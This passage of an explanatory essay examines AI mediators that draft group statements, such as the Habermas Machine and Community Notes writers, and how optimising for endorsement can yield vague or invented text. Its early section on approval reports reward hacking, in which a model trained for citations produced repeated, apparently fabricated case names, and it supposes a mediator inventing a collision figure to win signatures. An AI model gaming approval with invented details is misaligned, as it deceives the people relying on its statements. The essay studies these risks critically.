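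The evaluations also don't test the prediction about training. Li and Bakker's writer used Grok-4-fast to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes, both existing models. They improved its instructions by reading its output and added a filter for opinionated phrasing, but they didn't train it on ratings. X hasn't disclosed who runs the accounts that R Street Institute studied or which models those accounts use. A model trained at length to raise its notes' predicted intercept might write quite differently from any of these.

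### Approval without vagueness

Suppose a mediator's statements become more popular during training. One of its new drafts says the town should close Mill Lane because a closure "cut collisions by 60%" in the next town. The florist and the neighbour believe this and sign. The draft is definite and they both understand it the same way, but the mediator invented the figure.

Li and colleagues list persuasive but inaccurate notes as a separate risk from bland ones. They worry that a capable model could assemble impressive evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot. Asking whether a parent may stop at 8:40 would reveal what is wrong with the safety sentence, and checking the other town's records would reveal what is wrong with the collision figure, but neither check would reveal both problems.

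Rewarding precise-looking content to reduce vagueness could therefore make falsehood worse, because invented details earn the reward too. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a model for citations, and its rate rose from 0.06 to 0.61 citations per response. They extracted 12 case names from one set of 84 responses, and all 12 passed an automated check of their form. One name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, which they take as a sign that the model was repeating a memorised pattern. Others resembled real cases, and only a search of a legal database could show whether the citations were right.

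Approval can also rise for harmless reasons. Li and Bakker's raters were more likely to say that AI notes had good sources and unbiased language, and less likely to call them argumentative. A mediator that learned to describe the father's position fairly might gain his signature without removing anything from the closure. Real collision records might change the neighbour's mind about speed bumps, which is one purpose of deliberation.

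A graph of endorsement during training would look much the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, someone has to read the statements from before and after training, compare what they rule out, and check the facts they rely on.

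## What deliberation experiments show about vagueness

The Habermas Machine selects every statement by predicted agreement, so its statements are useful evidence on whether that kind of selection removes content from texts. Tessler and colleagues published their experiments with it in *Science* in October 2024. The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, who typically worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion, which averaged 65 words, then rated the machine's statements for agreement and quality. The members then criticised the winning statement and rated the machine's revisions.

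### The machine against human mediators

In one experiment, 75 groups of six each had one randomly chosen member mediate for the other five. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. In every round, the members compared one statement from the human mediator with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time, endorsed its statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the human mediators'. Length affected the ratings, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for it.

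Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't detectably differ on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

These ratings count against the idea that a machine built to win agreement will write noticeably emptier statements than a person would. But the human mediators' bonuses also depended on winning agreement. If both the machine and the mediators gave up content to win agreement, comparing them wouldn't show how much was lost. A harder test would compare the machine with a mediator paid to write the most specific statement the group would still accept.

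A statement can also be informative without being specific. One of the machine's statements about prisons says that the country should try to reduce the number of prisoners, with more community-based punishment and rehabilitation and fewer prison sentences, that new prisons may be necessary to relieve overcrowding, and that prison should be "a last resort for those who are a danger to society". Someone who hadn't read the group's opinions would learn a lot from this, but it would be less useful to a court sentencing a burglar with ten previous convictions, because the group's members might disagree about whether he is a danger to society.

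Outside readers are especially unlikely to notice that kind of ambiguity. A driver and a walker could each find the sentence closing Mill Lane "to through traffic" clear without realising that they understood it differently. Clarity ratings measure whether each reader found a meaning, so they can be high even when readers found different ones.

The machine's training may also have kept its statements from becoming vague. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the model that writes the drafts on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and trained the reward model partly to predict quality ratings. Participants can give a platitude a low quality rating even if they all agree with it, so the system that produced the good results wasn't optimised for endorsement alone. At most five people shared each statement, and it is easiest to find something specific that everyone accepts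 in groups that small.

### Selection, criticism and changes of mind

Tessler and colleagues ran ablation experiments with 1,692 people in 349 groups, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributed. In a later essay, they credit the simulated election, which chooses among 16 drafts, with doing the most to raise endorsement. The election therefore raised actual endorsement as well as predicted endorsement. Goodhart's law would also operate at this step, and we can't tell from higher endorsement whether the winning draft was vaguer or more specific than the other 15.

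The criticism stage gives members a way to resist vagueness. A father who can't tell from a draft whether he may stop on Mill Lane can say so, and the next draft can make this clear. Members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of comparisons. To check that this wasn't just because members had put in extra effort, Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups write criticisms, then compare statements generated with and without them. The groups ranked the statements generated with the criticisms higher. The criticisms could have made the statements either more definite or vaguer, since members can object to a detail or to the lack of one.

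Members' views on the original question are better evidence of substance. Before and after deliberating, they rated a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high", which the machine could not reword. Tessler and colleagues measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in every fifth group. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

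A further 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups' agreement didn't change, so exposure to other views doesn't seem to explain the effect. A group statement without content would give people little reason to change their views, so this is some evidence that the machine's statements had content. The evidence is indirect because people might also shift toward whatever they take to be the group's view. The fixed positions were also often general. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but supporters could still disagree about whom to release.

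### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement over cases

In 2026, Sally Dong, Luke Thorburn, Andrew Konya and Michiel Bakker, who also worked on the Habermas Machine, proposed a measure of ambiguity called DELTA in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. A varied group of raters judges how each policy in a set applies to each of a set of concrete cases. A policy is ambiguous to the extent that their verdicts conflict.

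Each rater answers two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The verdict x is 1 if the rater says that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, and 0 if the rater says the reverse. If the rater answers yes to both questions or no to both, x is 1/2. With x̄ⱼ as the raters' average verdict on case j, the score of a policy p over m cases is

DELTA(p) = (1/m) Σⱼ 4 x̄ⱼ (1 − x̄ⱼ)

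The chance that two randomly drawn verdicts on a case differ is 2x̄(1 − x̄), which is at most 1/2. Doubling it gives a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the verdicts split evenly.

Suppose four residents apply the sentence "The town should close Mill Lane to through traffic from 8:00 to 9:00 on school days" to three cases.

| Case | Verdicts | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
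| A commuter drives across without stopping at 8:15 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A van stops at 8:30 to deliver to the florist | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A parent stops at 8:40 to let a child out | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sentence's DELTA score is the average of the last column, about 0.58. Without the commuter, the same wording would score 0.88. Dong and colleagues therefore treat scores as useful only for comparing policies that the same raters have applied to the same cases.

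The safety sentence, "The town should make Mill Lane safer for children", could have a disagreement score of either 0 or 1 on the parent's case. If all four residents say that it permits the parent to stop and doesn't prohibit it, every verdict is 1 and the disagreement is 0. If they all say that it does neither, because it never mentions stopping, every verdict is 1/2 and the disagreement is 1. The residents understand the sentence the same way both times, and the score changes only because of whether they treat silence as permission.

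This happens because the score is the sum of how undecided individual raters are and how much they differ from one another. Someone could report the two quantities separately. The parent's case in the table gets its whole score from differences between raters, which is what "ambiguity" means here. The second set of answers about the safety sentence gets its whole score from indecision. A high total can therefore reflect conflicting readings or a text that doesn't address the case, and a very general text can also score zero.

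### How well simulated raters reproduce the human score

Asking people about dozens of cases for every policy is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built an automated version. They showed the language model GPT-5 two policies at a time and asked it to write cases that comply with one and violate the other. GPT-5 also invented 30 raters, in pairs with opposing interests, and described each rater in a few sentences. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions, playing each rater in turn.

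To test this version, they wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban on true threats to "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 American adults, split equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged every case. The rank correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

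Dong and colleagues call this association moderate, but the estimate is imprecise. If the 20 policies are treated as a sample of those the researchers might have written, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from just above zero to almost 0.8. The alternatives still did worse. Dictionary ratings of how concrete people find individual words had little relationship with the human scores, and asking language models to rate each policy's ambiguity directly did only slightly better. Asking the models to imagine cases and predict disagreement also did poorly, perhaps because they never had to judge a case.

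The researchers then built an adversarial set, designed to mislead measures that respond to how a text sounds. It drew on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic and contained 20 policies, 32 cases and 30 simulated raters. Ten policies used vague language but concerned a feature of the cases that all the raters would classify alike. The other ten sounded precise but depended on a term that two groups of raters understood differently. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous. The direct ratings by language models put the 20 policies in nearly the reverse order.

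The sentence about through traffic would fit among the precise-sounding policies, so this result shows a weakness in judging a text by its surface. The result is weaker evidence for DELTA, because the researchers described the raters in a way that should make them disagree about those terms. The test shows that the simulation follows its instructions, but not that real Australians would divide in the same way. Dong and colleagues say that someone could probably design a set to mislead DELTA too.

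Direct ratings can work when designers adapt them to one kind of text. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal had language models score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out according to whether an event happens. The models used criteria written for the task, and their scores helped predict which contracts people would later dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether DELTA predicts disputes over policies after they are implemented.

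### Ambiguity and support on Pol.is

The researchers expected ambiguity to help because people who disagree about individual cases might still accept a text that postpones the argument. They tested this on four public conversations from Pol.is. One was the 2015 consultation on ride-hailing that contributed to Taiwan's regulation of Uber. The other three were part of Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy in 2022.

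Pol.is had divided the participants in each conversation into two main opinion groups. Dong and colleagues scored how well a statement bridged the groups by its agreement rate in the group that agreed less. Rates based on a few votes are unreliable, so the main analysis used only statements to which at least 20% of each group had responded. They also repeated the analysis with cutoffs from zero to 90%.

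| Conversation | Statements at the 20% cutoff | Rank correlation of ambiguity with bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, Taiwan | 63 | Never distinguishable from zero |
| Production and consumption, Austria | 126 | Never distinguishable from zero |
| Housing, Austria | 91 | About −0.15 with no cutoff, no stable relationship otherwise |
| Energy, Austria | 133 | Negative at every cutoff, and −0.14 to −0.30 at cutoffs from 10% to 40% |

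In the ride-hailing and consumption conversations, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to +0.16. In the housing conversation, the result was positive at only one high cutoff, which could easily happen by chance among about 120 estimates. In the energy conversation, the correlation was negative and its interval excluded zero at cutoffs from 10% to 40%, so more ambiguous statements had less support across the groups. Dong and colleagues call the energy result suggestive because it appeared in only one conversation and was weaker when they correlated the scores themselves instead of the rankings.

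The researchers' method of scoring bridging should have helped ambiguous statements, which makes the lack of a positive result more striking. An ambiguous text can win on the lower camp's agreement rate when each precise text pleases only one camp, even if people settle on a reading at random. Votes to pass didn't count, so people who passed because a statement was unclear didn't lower its score. Perhaps many of the precise statements weren't divisive. An ambiguous statement has no advantage over a definite proposal that both camps like, and Dong and colleagues suggest that people may want to know what a proposal would do before they support it.

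Errors in the simulated scores could hide a real benefit of ambiguity. If the scores track human judgments of ambiguity as well here as they did for campus policies, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and bridging would appear as about 0.14. None of the four conversations is large enough to distinguish that from zero. All 413 statements together probably would reveal it, so the results are evidence against a correlation that large, but a true correlation of 0.2 could easily have gone undetected.

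That calculation may be too generous, because the researchers didn't compare the simulated raters with people in any of these conversations. GPT-5 had also translated the statements from Chinese and German, so DELTA scored wording that the voters never saw and that may have been clearer or more ambiguous than the original. Other features, such as a statement's length or how extreme it sounds, could also affect both its ambiguity and its support.

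### Ambiguity in the Habermas Machine's statements

The second analysis used the virtual citizens' assembly, where many groups had answered the same questions. Dong and colleagues scored 612 winning statements answering eight questions and ranked them by ambiguity within each question. They then examined how ambiguity related to 1,706 ratings of agreement from the 203 rounds in which at least one member had initially supported the proposal and at least one had opposed it.

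As ambiguity increased, the share of members who strongly agreed fell significantly. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral rose by a similar amount in total. Disagreement changed only modestly, so the more ambiguous statements didn't seem to win over opponents.

Suppose, to exaggerate the pattern, that five residents rate a definite proposal to close Mill Lane 7, 7, 7, 4 and 3, and an ambiguous version 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The mean falls from 5.6 to 4.2, and the share who agree falls from 60% to 40%. The three supporters give lower ratings and the other two don't change theirs, so the softer wording loses enthusiasm without gaining the wider acceptance it was meant to bring. A system that selected by either the mean or the share who agree would choose the definite version.

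The difficulty of the group's task could produce the same pattern. A group with one mild dissenter and a group that splits three to two both count as divided. For the second group, the machine might write a more hedged statement, and the members might agree with it less strongly because no text could have satisfied them all. Ambiguous statements would then get lower ratings even if precise ones would have rated lower still with the same groups.

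The comparison also included only winning statements. The machine had selected all 612 from larger sets of drafts by predicted preference, and the members had ranked them above the alternatives they saw. Drafts that failed because they were too ambiguous or too definite are therefore missing. If ambiguity helped some drafts win, a definite draft would have needed another strength to beat them, so comparing only winners would understate how much ambiguity helped.

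The same data allow a better comparison. The machine showed each group four drafts before the criticism stage and four after it, and members rated all of them. Scoring those drafts with DELTA would show whether the same people, with the same disagreements, preferred the more ambiguous ones. This comparison would still exclude the drafts that the machine discarded before anyone saw them.

Dong and colleagues told the human raters in the campus study to apply each policy like a referee and set aside their own views, but the prompt for the simulated raters asked how a person would answer "from their own point of view". Some of the measured ambiguity may therefore be disagreement about whether a policy is good. The simulated raters also didn't have to live in the country concerned. One who judged the British statements on prisons was a 67-year-old homeowner from Oakland County, Michigan, who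 wanted the savings from releasing prisoners to appear on her property tax bill.

### Which version of the hypothesis suffers

Evidence from two quite different sources counts against the claim that ambiguous statements generally win broader support in public deliberation. The researchers had predicted the opposite result. People in these settings don't seem to have interpreted unclear wording in their own favour often enough to make up for the support it lost.

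Trust could still change that, since voters in the experiments on vague candidates gave favourable readings mainly to candidates from their own party. Pol.is participants read statements from strangers, and the Habermas Machine's participants knew that an algorithm had written theirs. In a response described in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise the concern that the machine's apparent objectivity shaped how participants judged it. They argue that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. If so, that trust might have encouraged charitable readings, but the more ambiguous statements still didn't gain support.

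The claim that general statements attract more agreement remains largely untested. For the Pol.is and Habermas data, the simulated raters judged whether proposals were compatible with a statement and whether they contradicted it. A speed bump, a warden and a poster are all compatible with making Mill Lane safer, so the safety sentence could get a very low DELTA score while ruling out almost nothing. Dong and colleagues gave language models a similar example in their instructions for rating ambiguity directly. A call for more investment in renewable energy with affordable bills gets only 3 out of 7, partly because it includes no mechanism for people to argue about. A requirement that new commercial buildings reach net-zero emissions gets 6, since people could dispute whether carbon offsets count. The peacebuilders' remark that abstract statements attract agreement more easily is about generality,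 so a lack of correlation with DELTA doesn't contradict it.

The results also provide little evidence about stronger optimisation. They describe how ambiguity and support vary among existing texts, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens when a system searches for the highest score. In the earlier example with three drafts, the score tracked worth closely, but the mediator still usually chose the safety sentence once it had enough candidates. A mediator trained for a long time on endorsement alone could find wording unlike anything in these datasets.

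Neither dataset combines a large group with a machine that writes for everyone in it, which is where the pressure to leave things out should be greatest. The Pol.is conversations involved hundreds or thousands of people, but one participant wrote each statement and had no need to accommodate the rest. The Habermas Machine wrote statements meant to accommodate everyone, but only for groups of four or five people.

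## Scoring more than agreement

Designers can discourage vague statements by adding a second measure to the mediator's score, or by requiring each statement to satisfy fewer people. Either change also creates a new target, which the mediator can reach in ways the designers didn't intend.

### Quality ratings

Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their drafting model only on candidate texts with a mean quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They didn't filter by agreement, because they wanted drafts that took a range of stances for the reward model to choose from.

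If participants think a platitude is poor, the filter stops the model from learning to imitate it. But the reward model, which was trained on agreement ratings, still ranks drafts the same way. In the earlier example with three drafts, the safety sentence made up 2% of drafts and won 28% of the time with 16 candidates. If a filter cut its frequency to 0.5%, it would win about 8% of the time, but increasing the number of candidates to 64 would raise that to 27%.

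Quality and agreement ratings are also hard to separate. Choosing drafts by predicted agreement also raised their quality ratings, perhaps because the chosen drafts were better written or because people call a text good when they agree with it. Bakker and colleagues list the second possibility as a limitation. Leaving a member's opinion out of the drafting lowered that member's agreement but did not detectably lower their quality rating, which is some evidence that the two ratings don't overlap completely.

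Even an independent quality rating would help only if raters marked texts down for being vague. Otherwise, a fluent paragraph full of sympathy for the florist, the father and the neighbour might get a 6 for quality even if the engineer couldn't learn from it what to build.

### Rewards for novelty

Li and colleagues, who proposed training models on Community Notes ratings, suggest that besides the predicted bridging score, the model could earn a reward for notes with an unusual style or a different approach to framing or research. They want the model to keep experimenting so that it might find better ways of adding context than the ones raters already like.

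They give no formula and report no test. A simple version would measure how far a note is from recent notes, using numerical representations of their meaning, and add a multiple of that distance to the predicted score. This would discourage a model from repeating the same inoffensive note, but the model could still write a different inoffensive note each time. "Let every child's morning on Mill Lane begin in calm" is more original than the safety sentence but no more useful to the engineer. Rewarding new evidence would probably add more content than rewarding new phrasing, although a model could invent the evidence.

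Novelty also makes the main score less reliable. A reward model learns from ratings of existing notes, so its predictions are likely to be worst for notes unlike any of those, which is the extremal version of Goodhart's law. The novelty reward therefore seems better for producing varied drafts than for choosing the winner. For Mill Lane, it might help produce a four-part plan that nobody had submitted, but a well-known plan that everyone accepts shouldn't lose for being familiar.

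### A concreteness score

Konya and colleagues address vagueness most directly. After the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, they noted that groups usually agree more easily on inoffensive or abstract statements than on specific ones, so a bridging score based only on agreement may favour statements too abstract to base a peace agreement on. They call for automated measures of concreteness that can be combined with bridging scores, but leave building them to future work.

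Their own results include definite statements with broad support. At least 92% of each group agreed with a demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, and participants ranked it first among the five demands to world leaders. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity got 93%, and one to end occupation and settlement expansion got 84%.

How to combine the two scores matters a great deal when agreement varies so little. Across the ten final statements, agreement in the least supportive group ranged from 84% to 96%, so the highest rate was only 1.14 times the lowest. If the organisers had multiplied these rates by a concreteness score, a statement that scored 15% higher on concreteness than another would always have beaten it. They could instead set a minimum level of agreement and choose the most concrete statement that reached it. Above that minimum, the system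 would optimise only for measured concreteness.

That measure would need to stay accurate when statements are optimised for it. Asking a language model to rate a text directly worked badly for ambiguity, and rewarding visible detail invites irrelevant or invented details. A more principled approach would count the plans that a statement rules out, as in the example with four possible measures and 16 plans. But someone could game this count by adding a fifth measure that nobody wants, such as digging a moat across Mill Lane. Everyone would then sign "The town should not dig a moat", which rules out half of the 32 plans, as many as "The town should open a drop-off bay" does.

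The measure should count a plan that the statement rules out only if somebody might want that plan. Ruling out the moat, which nobody wants, would then add nothing. A statement that rules out plans somebody might want will usually have opponents somewhere, even if everyone in the group accepts it. This suggests measuring content by whether people outside the group would reject the statement.

### Penalising generic appeal

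Researchers who built chatbots faced a related problem a decade ago. Their models learned from millions of exchanges to choose the most probable reply to a message. Asked "what is your name", a model trained on film subtitles ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies are more alike than interesting ones. The probability of giving a name is divided among Robert, John and thousands of others, so each of them is less probable than a single stock phrase.

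Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, proposed choosing the reply that maximises

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the formula measures how much more likely the message makes the reply, a quantity related to mutual information. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 4% after this question and 2% in general, while "My name is Robert" has a probability of 1% after the question and 0.01% in general. "I don't know" scores higher when λ is zero, but "My name is Robert" overtakes it once λ exceeds about 0.26.

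The same objective can take another form, which ranks replies identically:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new term measures how easily someone could guess the message from the reply. Someone who reads "My name is Robert" can guess the question, but "I don't know" could follow almost anything.

The penalty on p(T) sometimes led the model to choose ungrammatical replies, because grammatical sentences are also more probable than garbled ones. The researchers therefore penalised only the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. For the second form, they generated a long list of likely replies and reordered it, which works only if the list contains some good ones. On Twitter conversations, reordering raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. The replies also overlapped more with ones people had written, but the researchers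 had chosen the test conversations partly for their interesting replies, which put dull replies at a disadvantage.

A similar penalty for group statements might be

score(s) = A_in(s) − λ A_out(s)

where A_in is the share of the group that agrees with statement s, and A_out is the share of outsiders who do. This formula is only an illustration, and so are the figures below, in which the outsiders are people from the rest of the town.

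| Statement | Group | Outsiders | λ = 0 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the lane, exempt deliveries and open a bay | 80% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Make Mill Lane safer for children | 96% | 95% | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Let ambulances use the lane at all times | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Let Mill Lane residents park free anywhere in town | 70% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

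The closure wins only when λ is between about 0.29 and 0.40. Below that range, the sentence about ambulances wins, and above it, free parking wins. The penalty cannot distinguish statements that outsiders reject for being definite from those they reject for being selfish.

The penalty also counts against a useful point because everyone accepts it. The sentence about ambulances is as definite as any in the table, and an engineer choosing a barrier needs that information. A designer could apply the penalty only when comparing complete proposals, and let each proposal keep any detail the whole group supports.

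A further problem arises if the outsiders hold the same mix of opinions as the group, because A_out is then about the same as A_in for every statement. The score becomes about (1 − λ)A_in, and for any λ below 1 the ranking is the same as for agreement alone. A national consultation might have no suitable outsiders. The chatbot penalty avoids this problem because p(T) averages over other messages, not other people. The closest equivalent for Mill Lane would be to ask whether a statement would answer other questions equally well. "We should balance everyone's needs" would suit nearly any of them. But adding the name of the street would make the statement easier to match to its question without telling the engineer anything.

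### Several statements instead of one

Designers can also use several statements instead of a single text meant to satisfy everybody. In the original *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues summarise a population's opinions in a slate of k statements, each representing an equal share of the n participants. They query a language model both to predict how a person would rate a statement and to write a statement that maximises the r-th highest rating in a set of people.

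The number r controls how widely a statement must appeal. If r covers the whole set, the query maximises the lowest rating, which tends to produce a lowest-common-denominator statement. If r is 1, the result can be exactly what one person thinks. Suppose that 40 of a hundred residents rate the full closure 6 out of 6, the other 60 rate it 1, and everyone rates the safety sentence 3. With r = 100, the safety sentence wins because its lowest rating is 3 and the closure's is 1. With r = 20, as for a slate of five, the closure wins because at least 20 people rate it 6, while nobody rates the safety sentence above 3. The process puts the closure on the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats the query with the other 80.

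If the queries work perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. A slate fails this condition if, for some rating θ, a coalition of at least n/k people would all rate another statement θ or higher but their assigned statements below θ. Five copies of the safety sentence would fail for Mill Lane, because 20 supporters of the closure would give a statement endorsing it a 6 and their assigned sentence a 3.

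The condition is much weaker for a single statement, because the coalition must then include everyone. If 99 residents rated the safety sentence 3 and would rate a compromise 6, one other person who already rated the safety sentence 6 would be enough to satisfy the condition. The guarantee therefore limits vagueness mainly by letting smaller groups have a statement of their own.

The rating question also matters. Fish and colleagues asked how well a statement captured a person's viewpoint, and intended the answer to reflect completeness as well as accuracy. Someone can agree entirely with the safety sentence and still say it captures their viewpoint poorly. They also required each person to have one statement that represents them well, and explain that spreading this representation across several statements about separate aspects of the topic would have led to "vague, inoffensive statements".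 The same guarantee could therefore hold for a slate of platitudes if people rated platitudes highly.

Researchers tested the process on abortion policy in August 2024. A hundred US residents wrote their opinions, and GPT-4o produced five statements from them. Another hundred people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched 20 of these raters to each statement to maximise the average rating.

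| | Generated by the process | Five statements requested directly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84% | 78% |
| Represented less than "well" | 1% | 3% |

Three of the five statements from the process were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Participants gave the ten statements across both slates an average rating of only 2.74, so they rejected much of what others had endorsed, which would be surprising if the statements were vague. But the direct request did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from allowing five statements.

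In early tests the model sometimes wrote vague statements, such as that abortion was a sensitive and controversial topic, so the researchers added a filter for texts that took no stance. The filter removed nothing in the final pilot. When they asked the model directly for a statement suited to a given r, changing r didn't change the text enough. So they used a separate clustering step to find people with similar views, and included some groups of only five or ten because they expected these to produce more specific statements.

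A 2025 successor, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, limits the total length of the slate rather than fixing the number of statements. Its algorithm generates several candidates within a length limit and keeps the one that the most people rate at or above a given level. If that level is high and people give top ratings only to complete accounts of their views, few people will rate a platitude that highly. If the level is low, the algorithm again favours statements that most people find tolerable.

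A slate achieves only part of the original goal. Five statements about Mill Lane might show the council that 40% of residents want a closure and 20% want speed bumps, but the engineer can't carry out all five. Someone still has to choose among them or negotiate a compromise.

### Fairness within one statement

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead build fairness into how a statement is written. They represent each member by a language model that is prompted with the member's opinion and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A member's utility for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities that the member's model assigns to its tokens. They then search for the text that maximises the lowest utility among the members.

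The formal guarantee covers a lottery over complete statements, not a single text. Here, a member's utility for a text is the probability that the member's model assigns to it. The lottery is in the "core" if no coalition could use its proportional share of the lottery's probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. Suppose two equal camps each value their own definite text at 1 and the other camp's at 0, while both value a platitude at v. Either camp could put its half of the probability on its own text and get 1/2, so a lottery that always chooses the platitude is in the core if v is above 1/2 but not if v is below it. With m equal camps the threshold is 1/m, so the guarantee does less to prevent a platitude as the town splits into more camps.

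Blair and Larson obtained no such guarantee for a single statement, but they describe how the search can make a statement vague. When no next token suits everyone, a method that considers one token at a time may choose an uninformative, noncommittal one. Looking several tokens ahead can help, because the father's model might score "close" poorly but score "close Mill Lane except to parents who stop" well.

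Looking ahead doesn't always work. When the question was whether we live in a golden age of democracy, the lookahead method produced a long statement that called the state of democracy "complex and multifaceted". Beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at once, produced a statement that we don't live in one, although some of the five members had said that we do.

The score may favour familiar wording, because maximising the probability of a text given someone's opinion is close to maximising p(T|S), the objective that made chatbots say "I don't know". The chatbot researchers' correction, applied here, would subtract λ times the log-probability that the same model gives the text without the opinion. Blair and Larson calculate a similar difference to check that prompts affect the relevant words, but they don't use it as a reward. They also found, in data from 42 participants,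 that a text's probability only weakly predicted people's ratings.

Results are given as the worst-off member's perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Across three questions, beam search averaged 2.87, the best of four drafts 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine using the same language model 9.67. In a further test with five questions and another language model, the best of 50 drafts did slightly better than beam search, at 7.43 against 7.84, so writing token by token isn't clearly necessary for a good score.

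One comparison used the opinions of 41 people about improving a county in Kentucky. Beam search produced the statement with the best perplexity, 3.29, which called for better roads and a community "inclusive and welcoming to all residents". The prompted Habermas Machine's statement had the worst, 14.08, but was the only one to propose traffic cameras and protection for tenants' rights. This was a single run, and clumsier writing may also have made the second statement harder to predict. Still, a council that chose by this score would have discarded the proposals that were easiest to act on.

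## Human selection and participant votes

Suppose an automated mediator predicts that 90% of residents will endorse closing Mill Lane and opening a drop-off bay, and that 96% will endorse making the lane safer for children. When the residents vote, 62% endorse the closure and 95% endorse the safety statement. The vote shows that the mediator was wrong about the closure and right about the safety statement, but an engineer still couldn't work out what to build from the safety statement.

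A human vote replaces a model's prediction of endorsement with actual endorsement. But the vote still measures endorsement, so it doesn't by itself show whether an endorsed statement is useful. It can show usefulness only if voters mark statements down for being vague, which depends partly on the question on the ballot and the statements listed there.

### The peacebuilders' process

The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues of 2024 ended with a vote of this kind. Konya and colleagues ran them from April to July with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, because the organisers thought a joint one would fail without more trust. All three groups then held a joint dialogue, with about 120 participants. Each dialogue had four steps:

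1. Participants answered open questions anonymously on Remesh and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software predicted the missing votes.
2. The organisers used bridging scores to select answers that seemed to have support across the groups.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the separate ideas in those answers and wrote a clear statement of each, keeping to the participants' own wording.
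4. The participants voted on all the statements, and the organisers counted only votes that people had actually cast.

For the joint dialogue, the model was instructed to write statements that were concise but not vague. The organisers had no measure of vagueness to check whether it complied.

The final vote guarded against errors in the earlier steps. A predicted vote could be wrong, the model could distort an idea, and the language experts who corrected its drafts could be biased. The final count used simple arithmetic that anyone could repeat.

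Representatives of each side also jointly reviewed the questions before participants saw them, the statements before the final vote, and the results afterwards. People who discuss a text can find problems that a vote would miss, as happened after the first dialogue. The Israeli Jewish participants had listed "red lines", acts they would not accept from the other side, and one was justifying the attack of October 7. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders discussed the results, some worried that this red line would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. The group agreed that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not.

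"Justification" was ambiguous in the same way as "through traffic", and a high endorsement rate would not have revealed it. People noticed the ambiguity because they discussed what the rule would prohibit.

Translation could create the same problem. The joint dialogue took place in Hebrew, Arabic and English, and Google Translate translated participants' answers as they arrived, with no human check. Two people could vote on the same answer after reading slightly different claims. Native speakers later compared the three versions of each final statement and corrected them. Without that step, a final statement could have been clear in every language but meant different things to the two sides.

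Joint review can also make a text blander. The statements went to a vote only after a group representing all sides considered them fair, so a reviewer could have objected to a detail that most participants wanted. Konya and colleagues don't report how the reviews changed the statements. They also published only selected results, mainly statements intended for outside audiences, so readers can't calculate how often the final vote overturned a prediction. The voters were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the figures don't show what Israelis or Palestinians in general would accept.

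### What ranking added

In the final vote, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale and then ranked the statements. The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders.

| Demand | Lowest agreement in any group | Ranking score | Place in runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
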